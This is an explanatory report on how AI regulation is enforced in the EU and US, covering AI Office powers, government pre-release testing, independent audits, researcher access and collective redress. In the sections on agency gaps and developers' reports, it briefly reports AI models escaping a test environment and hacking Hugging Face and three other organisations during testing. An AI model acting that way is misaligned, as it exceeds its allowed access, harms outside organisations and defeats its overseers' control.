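# Independent audits, researcher access and collective redress in the enforcement of AI regulation

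## How AI rules are enforced

AI regulation sets legal duties for companies that develop, sell or use artificial intelligence. For example, a developer may have to assess whether its model could cause large-scale harm, and the maker of a chatbot may have to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Enforcement means checking whether companies meet these duties and acting when they do not. Public agencies do most of this work in Europe and the United States. Lawmakers in both places have also debated, and partly adopted, three ways to involve others: independent audits of AI products and developers, legal access for outside researchers, and lawsuits on behalf of many people at once.

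### The tasks of enforcement

Enforcement consists of four tasks: detecting that a company has broken a rule, proving it to the standard that an agency or court requires, imposing a sanction such as a fine or an order to withdraw the product, and compensating the people harmed. One body need not do all four. A fine usually goes to the government, so an agency can detect, prove and punish a breach without any injured person receiving money. Similarly, a court can award damages to one injured person and leave the product on sale.

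Legal systems also differ in when checks happen. Under a pre-market rule, a company may not sell a product until somebody has examined it, as with new medicines. Without such a rule, the company sells on its own responsibility, and agencies or courts step in once there is evidence of a breach or an injury. Periodic checks of products or companies already in business fall between the two. A yearly check may prevent later harm, but it can also come months after the model it concerns was released. "Independent audit" can mean either a pre-market or a periodic examination, and much confusion in debates about AI comes from not specifying which.

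Enforcement can follow harm, as in a European case from January 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened an investigation into the social network X over its AI tool Grok after manipulated sexual images had appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A later ban specifically on AI systems that generate such images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

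### Public enforcers in the European Union

The main European statute is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and whose duties take effect in stages. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks and be built into many products, while a system is the finished product people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications.

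The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises models, while most systems fall to national market surveillance authorities, which check products on each member state's market. There are large exceptions, which the EU widened in July 2026. Under the European Commission's amended *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or company group also developed the general-purpose model underneath it. The office also has sole supervision of systems built into the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act. National authorities keep some systems even when one company makes both the system and the model, including AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. A national authority that suspects a breach in an area the AI Office supervises can ask the office to investigate, and the office has four months to say whether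 it will act.

The AI Office has the powers of an ordinary product inspectorate over the systems it supervises. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* states that its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The office may also act on a complaint, appoint outside experts and auditors, and recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes an online tool that any person or company can use to report a suspected breach by the provider of a system the office supervises. Whistleblowers have a separate tool, and companies that build products on another company's model have their own channel for reporting the model's developer.

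In July 2026 the office had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Some campaigners consider these numbers small for the task.

### Evaluations under Article 92

The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules themselves. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), test the model itself (Article 92), and require the developer to change its practice or, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). If the developer offers commitments that deal with a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission can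 also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission (2026) calls technical "compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice, and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate an AI model. The first is to assess whether the developer meets its duties, if the documents leave that unclear. The second is to investigate "systemic risks", roughly risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The office typically does this after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. In both cases, it first consults the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and the Commission decides separately whether the developer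 broke the law.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), dated 20 July, sets out the practical rules. An evaluation that needs access to the model starts with a decision stating what access the developer must give, by what means and by when. This can go far beyond black-box access, which means sending questions to the model and reading the answers. The Commission may ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour) and access to the computers that host the model. It may have all the access that the developer's own employees have, and it may require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

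The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation on its behalf. It can choose them from a standing list after a public call, or directly from the scientific panel. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The developer may object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if serious doubts arise later. These experts differ from auditors in the usual sense because the public authority chooses them and sets the question.

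Before fining a developer, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. It must impose the fine within five years of the conduct. Investigative steps restart this period, up to a limit of ten years, excluding time in court. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures without first completing these steps if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. These measures may include keeping a model off the market. They are the only way these procedural rules allow the Commission to stop a release in advance. The AI Act does not generally require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

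### State attorneys general in the United States

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Office. The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices in general, and the states handle much of the remaining enforcement. Each state's attorney general, its chief law officer and in most states an elected official, enforces state consumer protection laws, which apply to chatbots as they do to other products. Attorneys general can demand documents before they sue, and they can ask a court to stop a practice, impose civil penalties and, often, order repayment to consumers.

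States have begun to add duties specific to AI. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In these laws, a frontier model is roughly a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Here too, the attorney general has to go to court and persuade a judge, whereas the European Commission can impose a fine by its own decision and leave the company to challenge it.

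### Government testing before release

As an alternative to private auditing, governments also test AI models themselves, usually by agreement with the developers and often before release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does this testing. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), by May 2026 CAISI had voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it concentrated on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models with the developers' cooperation, both before and after release, but it has no power to forbid a release.

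A more ambitious scheme began with the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Agencies were to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. Under the order, the scheme may not be read as authorising any compulsory licence or approval, and it creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

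Officials finished the detailed framework around 1 August and presented it to about a dozen companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. The framework exempts open models, which anyone can download and modify, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The White House did not publish the text. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for it in September, according to Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, as Allen (2026) recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure.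 Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists among them a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

Outsiders cannot easily judge how voluntary the scheme is in practice. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) recalls two episodes from June 2026, before the framework existed. An export-control order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, and officials approved each partner. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

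### The three instruments

In an independent audit, or third-party audit, a body outside both the company and the government checks whether a product or developer meets stated requirements, or whether the company's claims are true. In the EU, some products need such a check before sale, as part of what is called conformity assessment. A notified body, which is an organisation, often private, authorised by a member state, carries out the check. American proposals deal more with periodic audits of developers already in business.

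Researcher access is a legal right for outsiders to study a product or the data a company holds about it. For instance, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers approved by a public authority a right to non-public data from the largest platforms. A related measure, the safe harbour, protects people from lawsuits and account bans when they test a system in good faith.

Collective redress is a court procedure that combines many people's claims to stop a practice, obtain compensation, or both. Americans know it as the class action. In the EU it usually takes the form of a representative action, which a consumer organisation or public body designated as a "qualified entity" brings on behalf of consumers. The AI Act amended the directive on these actions so that qualified entities can also bring them for breaches of the Act.

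### One chatbot from design to court

Suppose a company in Vienna sells a chatbot called Tansy, which answers health questions from the public in Europe and the United States. Tansy is built on a general-purpose model that the company pays an American developer to use. Tansy sometimes tells parents to give a small child an adult's dose of fever medicine.

Government testers would have the first chance to examine the American developer's model, while the developer is preparing it. They would probably miss the fault, because the White House scheme selects models by their cyber abilities and CAISI looks mainly for threats to national security. The Vienna company's product may not exist yet.

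The checks Tansy needs before it goes on sale depend on what the company says it is for. If the company markets it as a tool for diagnosis or treatment, European medical device law applies, and a notified body must examine most software of that kind before sale. From August 2028, that examination will include the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, under the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the company sells Tansy as a source of general health information, the AI Act does not require an outside examination, but the company must tell users that they are talking to a machine. It may also hire an auditor voluntarily.

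Once Tansy is in use, a researcher could find the fault by asking it several hundred questions about doses and comparing its answers with clinical guidelines. The company might close the researcher's account for breaching its terms, a problem that a safe harbour addresses. To learn how many parents had received the wrong dose, the researcher would need the company's conversation records, and therefore a legal right to access them. If a law or contract provided for periodic audits, an auditor could see complaints in the company's files at the next scheduled visit.

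Then a child falls ill and the parents complain. In Europe the complaint goes to a national authority, because the company selling Tansy did not develop the model. If the American developer had sold the chatbot itself, the AI Office would be responsible, unless Tansy were a medical device. For a high-risk system, a national authority must take measures within seven days of receiving a report of a serious incident, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. If the authority has tried and failed to get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply it. The AI Act gives authorities much less to work with if Tansy is a general information service. Tansy must disclose that it is a machine, but wrong advice about a dose does not in itself breach that duty, so the authorities would have to rely on consumer and product safety law. An Article 92 evaluation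 would be unlikely unless the fault pointed to a breach by the model's developer or to a much wider danger.

In the United States, a state attorney general could act at the same point, for instance if the company had advertised Tansy as safe for children. The attorney general would demand the company's test results and customer complaints, and could then sue for penalties and a court order to stop the advertising.

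The parents would normally need a private lawsuit or a settlement to get compensation for their child's injury. They could sue alone, but if Tansy had given the same advice to thousands of families, a qualified entity in Europe or a group of American plaintiffs could try to combine the claims and seek both money and an order to correct the chatbot. The claimants would still have to prove what Tansy told each family and that the advice caused the injury. For that they would need the researcher's tests, whatever the agencies had made public, or a court order for the company's records.

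## The argument for enforcement by outsiders

Advocates of independent audits, researcher access and collective redress give different reasons for each, but the reasons fit into one argument with five premises:

1. Public agencies lack the staff, skill and information to check AI developers.
2. Nobody can rely on developers' own reports without checking them.
3. Outsiders can find problems that both agencies and developers miss.
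4. Lawmakers can arrange outsiders' incentives so that their work serves the public.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost in money, delay and leaked secrets.

Together these claims support giving outsiders a legal role in enforcement, but any one of them could be false. For example, someone may agree that agencies are short of staff and that developers' reports need checking, and still conclude that the solution is a larger agency.

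### Theories of public and private enforcement

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) set out the basic economic model of deterrence, in which a person or company considering an offence compares the gain with the expected penalty. For someone indifferent to risk, the expected penalty is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion could save €20 million by skipping required safety tests. The maximum fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would be 3% of turnover, or €300 million. If the chance of that fine is 5%, the expected penalty is €15 million, which is less than the developer would save. At 10%, it rises to €30 million, and skipping the tests is no longer profitable. Outsiders who uncover more breaches raise the probability of punishment without changing the fine.

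Becker's model also contains an argument against paying for more detection. Investigators cost money, while a fine mostly moves money from the offender to the state, so a government might prefer to catch few offenders and fine them heavily. On that reasoning, lawmakers could raise the maximum fine and do without auditors, but this approach is limited because no company can pay more than it owns.

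*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares safety rules set in advance with lawsuits after an injury on four considerations. Lawsuits have the advantage when companies know more about a risk than the regulator does, because the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Lawsuits also tend to cost less to administer, since courts act only where harm has occurred. Regulation has the advantage when the harm could exceed the company's assets, or when the company would probably escape a lawsuit, for instance because the cause is hard to trace or each victim has lost too little to sue. AI has features that favor each approach. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, but a large cyberattack could cause more damage than a developer could pay for, and a chatbot's bad advice may leave no record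 that the victim can find.

Shavell concluded that society should generally use regulation and liability together. Outside enforcement can address a weakness in each. An audit can give a regulator some of the developer's knowledge, and collective redress makes it harder for a company to avoid being sued when it causes many people small losses.

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, addresses a different problem, regulatory capture. Regulators often achieve more by cooperating with companies than by punishing them, but close cooperation makes it easier for companies to win the regulator over. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed "tripartism", which gives public-interest groups the right to see all the information the regulator has, to take part when the regulator negotiates with a company, and to sue or prosecute under the same statute. A company would then have to win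 over the group as well as the regulator. Because a company might do that too, they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role. They also recognised that a zealous group could wreck useful cooperation. In the EU, the qualified entities that bring representative actions have a version of the right to sue. The AI Office's "compliance dialogues" with developers are the sort of cooperation that worried Ayres and Braithwaite.

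### Premise 1: agencies lack staff, skill and information

The AI Office's compliance and safety units, the two closest to developers, together employed 71 people when enforcement began in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the safety unit at 36 people, while Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it had over 40, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). It is less clear when more staff will arrive. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people, but Politis dates about 40 new posts in the two units to 2027.

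National authorities are further behind. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the bodies that would enforce the Act. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for 8 of the 27. The Future of Life Institute found that by 17 June only nine states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that authorises private assessors.

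According to the implementing bill before the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, the Federal Network Agency would need an estimated 33.2 posts for its new tasks, and staff, materials and overheads would cost about €6.2 million a year. A government reply to the Bundestag said that on 1 January 2026 the agency's telecommunications division had the equivalent of 34 full-time staff, out of 1,283, supervising compliance with the AI Act and the Digital Services Act together. The digital industry association Bitkom puts the additional staff for the AI Act's tasks at just over 60 and wants the authorities to use AI to keep up.

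Money is only part of the difficulty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest case for private auditing, argues that most governments struggle to recruit and keep people with the necessary expertise, and to adapt as quickly as the technology changes.

Defenders of public agencies reply that such figures reflect a political choice. Governments can evidently get expertise if they pay for it. Britain's AI Security Institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and at least two of the office's staff moved to the institute in 2025. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have also found safety problems that developers fixed before release, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge.

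The shortage of experts also affects private bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, considers outside assessment valuable but says few organisations can do it rigorously and securely. Premise 1 is therefore well supported as a description of European agencies in 2026, but much weaker as a claim about what agencies could become or as a reason to think private auditors would find it easier to recruit.

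Some enforcement gaps come from the law itself rather than a lack of staff. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it was unclear whether the AI Act applied, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Uuk (2026) relays this account from the *New York Times* in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. An outsider enforcing the Act would have faced the same exemption.

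### Premise 2: developers' reports need checking

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to distrust self-assessment. A developer may not understand its own system, particularly if its staff share the same assumptions and keep doubts to themselves. It also has a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether a model is safe enough loses money by delaying it. Managers can press safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early. Outsiders can learn little from public reports, because developers often omit how they ran a test and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators they used.

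Supporters of enforcement by outsiders often compare AI with other industries. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress to license independent verification organisations (IVOs). It lists aircraft, medicines and company accounts as fields in which the producer's own judgement is not final. Hatheway also cites medicines. The comparison is good evidence that producers need checking, but it does not show who should check them. Government agencies certify aircraft and approve medicines, and only company accounts are checked mainly by private auditors.

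On the other hand, developers know their systems best, sometimes report things that embarrass them, and can face lawsuits and fines for false statements. OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic disclosed days later that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. Self-reports like these contain real information, but a reader who sees four disclosed intrusions cannot tell whether there were more. Premise 2 relies only on this uncertainty, which would remain even with an honest company, because it could have overlooked something.

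### Premise 3: outsiders can find what others miss

An outsider may have skills that the developer lacks. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of tests in highly specialised or classified areas. An auditor who works with several developers can also compare them and notice that one lacks a safeguard the others have. Researchers are free to choose their own questions. In *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties group, Bogen (2025) observes that open-ended inquiry can uncover harms that nobody had thought to list. Bogen adds that inquiry is most independent when the company controls neither its scope nor how the researchers describe their findings.

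In an expert survey cited by Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, third-party assessment ranked among the most effective ways to reduce AI risks. The survey reflects informed opinion but doesn't measure how many problems such assessments find.

The record of actual discoveries is thinner, and some of the best examples come from British and American government testers. Their successes support having someone outside the company check developers, but they don't show that private outsiders find what agencies miss. A closer example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

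Most outside assessors see only what an ordinary user sees, and they usually test a model once, although the developer may change it weeks later. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes existing work to check AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Even compulsory checks can be ineffective. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

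Supporters can fairly answer that these are faults of access and scope, which a legislature could correct. But the claim that outsiders can find what others miss then depends on the law letting them see enough and ask the right questions, and few laws have done both.

### Premise 4: outsiders' incentives can serve the public

Each kind of outsider has interests of its own. The company under examination often chooses and pays the auditor. Tech Policy Press adds that many organisations assessing AI are small, so they risk becoming financially dependent on the companies whose products they test. Academic researchers need results they can publish. Lawyers and the investors who fund lawsuits may prefer a quick settlement to a better result for the claimants.

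Supporters of auditing have proposed ways to keep auditors independent of the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and people to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want standard contract terms that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a nonprofit body with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a market in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed independent verification organizations check them, and developers choose whether to take part. Fathom also welcomes a proposal for pooled funding, which would make each auditor less financially dependent on its client.

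The CDT accepts that outside assessment can be useful, but warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". An opt-in scheme has to attract companies, for instance by offering legal protection, but more generous protection gives them less reason to fear a lawsuit. Financial auditing is also a cautionary example, since conflicts of interest persisted after the reforms that followed Enron's collapse.

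Another problem is that the remedies need a competent public body to license auditors, inspect their work and punish negligence, but according to premise 1, public bodies lack competence. Both claims can be true only if supervising auditors is much easier than supervising developers. It could plausibly take far fewer staff, because an agency can examine a sample of audits. But it is less likely to take much less skill, because an official who cannot judge a safety test will also struggle to judge an auditor's opinion of it.

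Auditing also requires meaningful safety standards and strong incentives to comply, according to Brundage and colleagues. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticized OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework for making third-party audits and several other duties depend on prerequisites without stating them.

Another answer is Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of rivalry. Auditors, researchers and claimants' lawyers have different biases, so a researcher may want to publish a finding that an auditor would like to suppress. Rivalry works only if the others can get the evidence, because nobody can contradict the auditor's report if it is secret and only the auditor has access.

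### Premise 5: the benefit exceeds the cost

Estimates of the cost exist mainly for lawsuits. *The Impact of Increased Mass Litigation in Europe* (Erixon, Guinea and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more collective litigation would cost European businesses between €28.3 billion and €84.8 billion. It takes estimates of the effects in the United States and assumes that 10, 20 or 30% of those effects would appear in Europe. The range therefore comes from the assumed percentages rather than observed European costs, and it covers litigation across the whole economy. The European Justice Forum, a coalition that campaigns on civil justice and has businesses among its members, commissioned the study.

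Its qualitative argument is stronger. Erixon and colleagues point out that the EU already has detailed rules and active regulators, so private lawsuits add to the cost of regulation instead of replacing it. A company that complies with every rule may still have to defend itself in court. But they also acknowledge that public regulation has costs, citing an estimate that EU regulation costs as much as €150 billion a year in administration.

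Bitkom warns that the bodies that must examine some high-risk AI systems before sale could become a bottleneck. This objection applies much less to periodic audits than to pre-market ones. On the concern about secrets, Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers under strict contracts. They suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive documents on site.

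The benefits are harder to measure. Supporters expect fewer accidents, easier insurance and more confident customers, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents such checks as a way to increase adoption of AI. If an accident would be severe enough, an audit could be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk only slightly. For example, if an annual audit cost €5 million and the accident it might prevent would cause €10 billion of damage, the audit would pay for itself by making the accident 0.05 percentage points less likely each year. But no one can currently measure a change that small, so the calculation can justify almost any audit, including a useless one. The calculation is harder still if only some developers take part, because careful developers would pay for audits while careless rivals avoided them.

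### Should the money go to public agencies instead?

Some critics accept that developers need more checking but object to private outsiders doing it. They think the money and experts should go to public agencies. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that the AI Office's compliance and safety units alone need at least 200 staff, according to Transformer. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission in an open letter to raise enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also led a letter asking for independent national market surveillance authorities, according to CAIDP's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*.

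Expanding the AI Office's two units from 71 people to Voss's figure of 200 would cost a modest sum, roughly €24 million a year. This assumes the German bill's average of about €188,000 per post, including overheads, and Brussels salaries may differ. Even so, the office seems to be limited more by recruitment, and the will to recruit, than by its budget.

Private oversight could make it harder for agencies to build their own expertise. Auditing firms would compete with them for the same few experts and might pay more. Politicians could also cite the auditors as a reason not to fund an inspectorate, and an agency that never inspects a model would gradually lose the ability to tell a good audit from a bad one. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of delegation, since the regulator had deferred too much to the manufacturer's own certification. But independent auditors are not the manufacturer's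 employees, so the case does not show that they would fail in the same way.

Audits could also give companies credibility they haven't earned. A company might pass a narrow audit of its paperwork and advertise the result as proof that its model is safe. Financial auditors call this the "expectations gap", because the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues propose labelling each audit with its level of assurance, which would help expert readers more than ordinary customers.

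Advocates of outside enforcement reply to the public-capacity objection mainly by proposing that governments set the rules and supervise, while private auditors do most of the examining. They also think it is dangerous to give one institution all the power over AI oversight, since a government has its own political and military interests in the technology. These arguments answer the proposal to rely on agencies alone, but not the proposal to build an agency first and license auditors once it is competent to supervise them.

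The objection is strongest against audits, which resemble an agency's inspections and need the same specialists. It is weaker against researcher access and collective redress. University researchers do not normally replace inspectors, and public agencies rarely obtain compensation for each injured person, so a larger AI Office would still leave work for researchers and courts.

### What each instrument does

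Bogen argues that no single group, type of inquiry or degree of independence can meet every goal of AI assessment. The same is true of enforcement more broadly. Audits can prevent harm because an auditor does not have to wait for an injury, but only a pre-market audit can keep a faulty product from being sold at all. Brundage and colleagues, who focus mostly on developers already in business, propose periodic examinations of the whole company, extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between.

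Researchers can find problems that no audit standard covers. An auditor might confirm that the company selling the health chatbot Tansy has a procedure for medical complaints without checking the doses the chatbot recommends for children. A researcher might check those doses and find an error, but could not order the company to correct it or pay the families.

Collective redress can do both through a court. In Becker's terms, it deters by adding damages to the expected penalty. How much lawsuits deter AI companies in practice is a separate question. Redress is also a poor remedy for a disaster whose cost exceeds the company's assets.

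### Which premises are empirical

Premises 1, 2 and 3 are empirical. Researchers can count an agency's experts, compare developers' reports with what investigators later find, and check how many of the problems outsiders discover were already on the developer's internal list. The last comparison would be the most useful test of premise 3, but it requires access to the list. Premise 4 is empirical once somebody specifies an arrangement. A trial could show, for example, whether pooled funding makes auditors report more faults. Premise 5 is only partly empirical. Evidence can establish what an audit costs and perhaps how many injuries it prevents, but how long to delay a useful product to avoid one injury, and who should pay for the delay, are questions of value.

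## Audits before sale under European law

EU law requires pre-market audits for a few kinds of AI product. It lets makers assess most other high-risk systems themselves, and it requires no outside approval for general-purpose models.

### What counts as a pre-market audit

In a pre-market audit, strictly defined, a body outside both the company and the government checks a product against requirements fixed in advance. The audit must finish before anyone can buy or use the product, and the maker may not sell the product if it fails.

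Several other checks resemble this but lack at least one of the conditions. In a self-assessment, the maker examines its own product. An evaluation measures a model's abilities without deciding whether they are acceptable. A certificate only records that somebody has checked something. A company can earn one for its management procedures years after it began selling, even if nobody has tested the product. Government testers such as CAISI are public bodies, and they mostly cannot stop a release.

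The AI Act's term for an audit before sale is "conformity assessment". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act, defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The term covers both a maker's self-assessment and an examination by a notified body. A company can therefore truthfully say that its system has passed a conformity assessment even if no outsider has examined it.

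### Which systems are high-risk

Only high-risk AI systems need a conformity assessment. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift, toy or medical device, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. A system is also high-risk if it is intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

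The maker classifies its own system. It may decide that a system in one of the eight areas poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must record its reasons and register the system. This exception does not cover systems that profile people. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, also narrowed the product category. An AI feature that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

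The amendments postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, according to the official text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

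### Self-assessment or a notified body

Under the wording quoted in *Article 43 conformity assessment*, makers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas of Annex III. A program that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers can therefore go on sale without an outside audit, however many people it affects.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out how a maker assesses its own high-risk system. The maker checks that its quality management system (its internal rules for designing, testing and monitoring products) meets the Act's standard. It then checks its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Finally, it checks that it developed the system, and will monitor it, as the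 documentation describes. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

Biometric systems, such as facial recognition and software that infers emotions, are the exception. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, their makers may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if they have fully applied the official technical standards. A maker must generally use a notified body if the standards do not exist or it has applied only part of them. Makers can normally choose which notified body to use. But when the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public market surveillance authority takes that body's place, so the examination is not a third-party audit in the strict sense.

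AI in regulated products goes through the assessment set by the law for that product, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by applying official standards. It can do so for a product containing such AI only if it has also applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. For cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery, the AI Act's requirements apply only through those products' own safety laws. The Commission must write the additional rules for machinery so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

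The Omnibus also created a different arrangement for the systems that the AI Office supervises. If one of them needs an outside assessment, the maker applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body does it badly. The maker pays the notified body but does not choose it. The arrangement mostly concerns biometric systems, because the other uses in Annex III need no outside assessor.

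### What a notified body examines

The full procedure, in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, has two parts. In the first, the notified body examines the quality management system. The maker must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, so it cannot apply to several at once and keep the most favourable decision.

In the second part, the notified body examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system. It has full access to the data used for training and testing, if necessary by remote connection. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the maker's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. It may see the trained model, including the parameters, only after all other reasonable means of checking compliance have proved insufficient. If the system fails because of its training data, the maker must retrain it before applying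 again.

Suppose the Vienna company sells its health chatbot Tansy as a tool for diagnosis. The notified body would read the company's account of how it tested medical advice, and could ask for a test of doses for small children, which might reveal the error about fever medicine. But it could also accept a well-written file that never mentions children, since the depth of the examination depends on what makes the assessor suspicious. In the French breast-implant scandal, a notified body approved the maker's quality system without discovering that the implants contained industrial silicone.

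A maker that passes the pre-market audit receives a certificate, valid for up to five years for regulated products and four years for uses in Annex III. The notified body that conducted the audit then carries out periodic audits to check whether the maker still follows its approved procedures, and may test the system again.

### Harmonised standards

The Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy without specifying a figure or a way to measure it. Harmonised standards are meant to supply these details. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal.

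If a system meets a published standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can rebut this "presumption of conformity" by showing that the system falls short of the Act despite meeting the standard. A maker that does not follow the standards can still comply with the law, but it must demonstrate compliance without the presumption. If suitable standards do not appear, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same effect.

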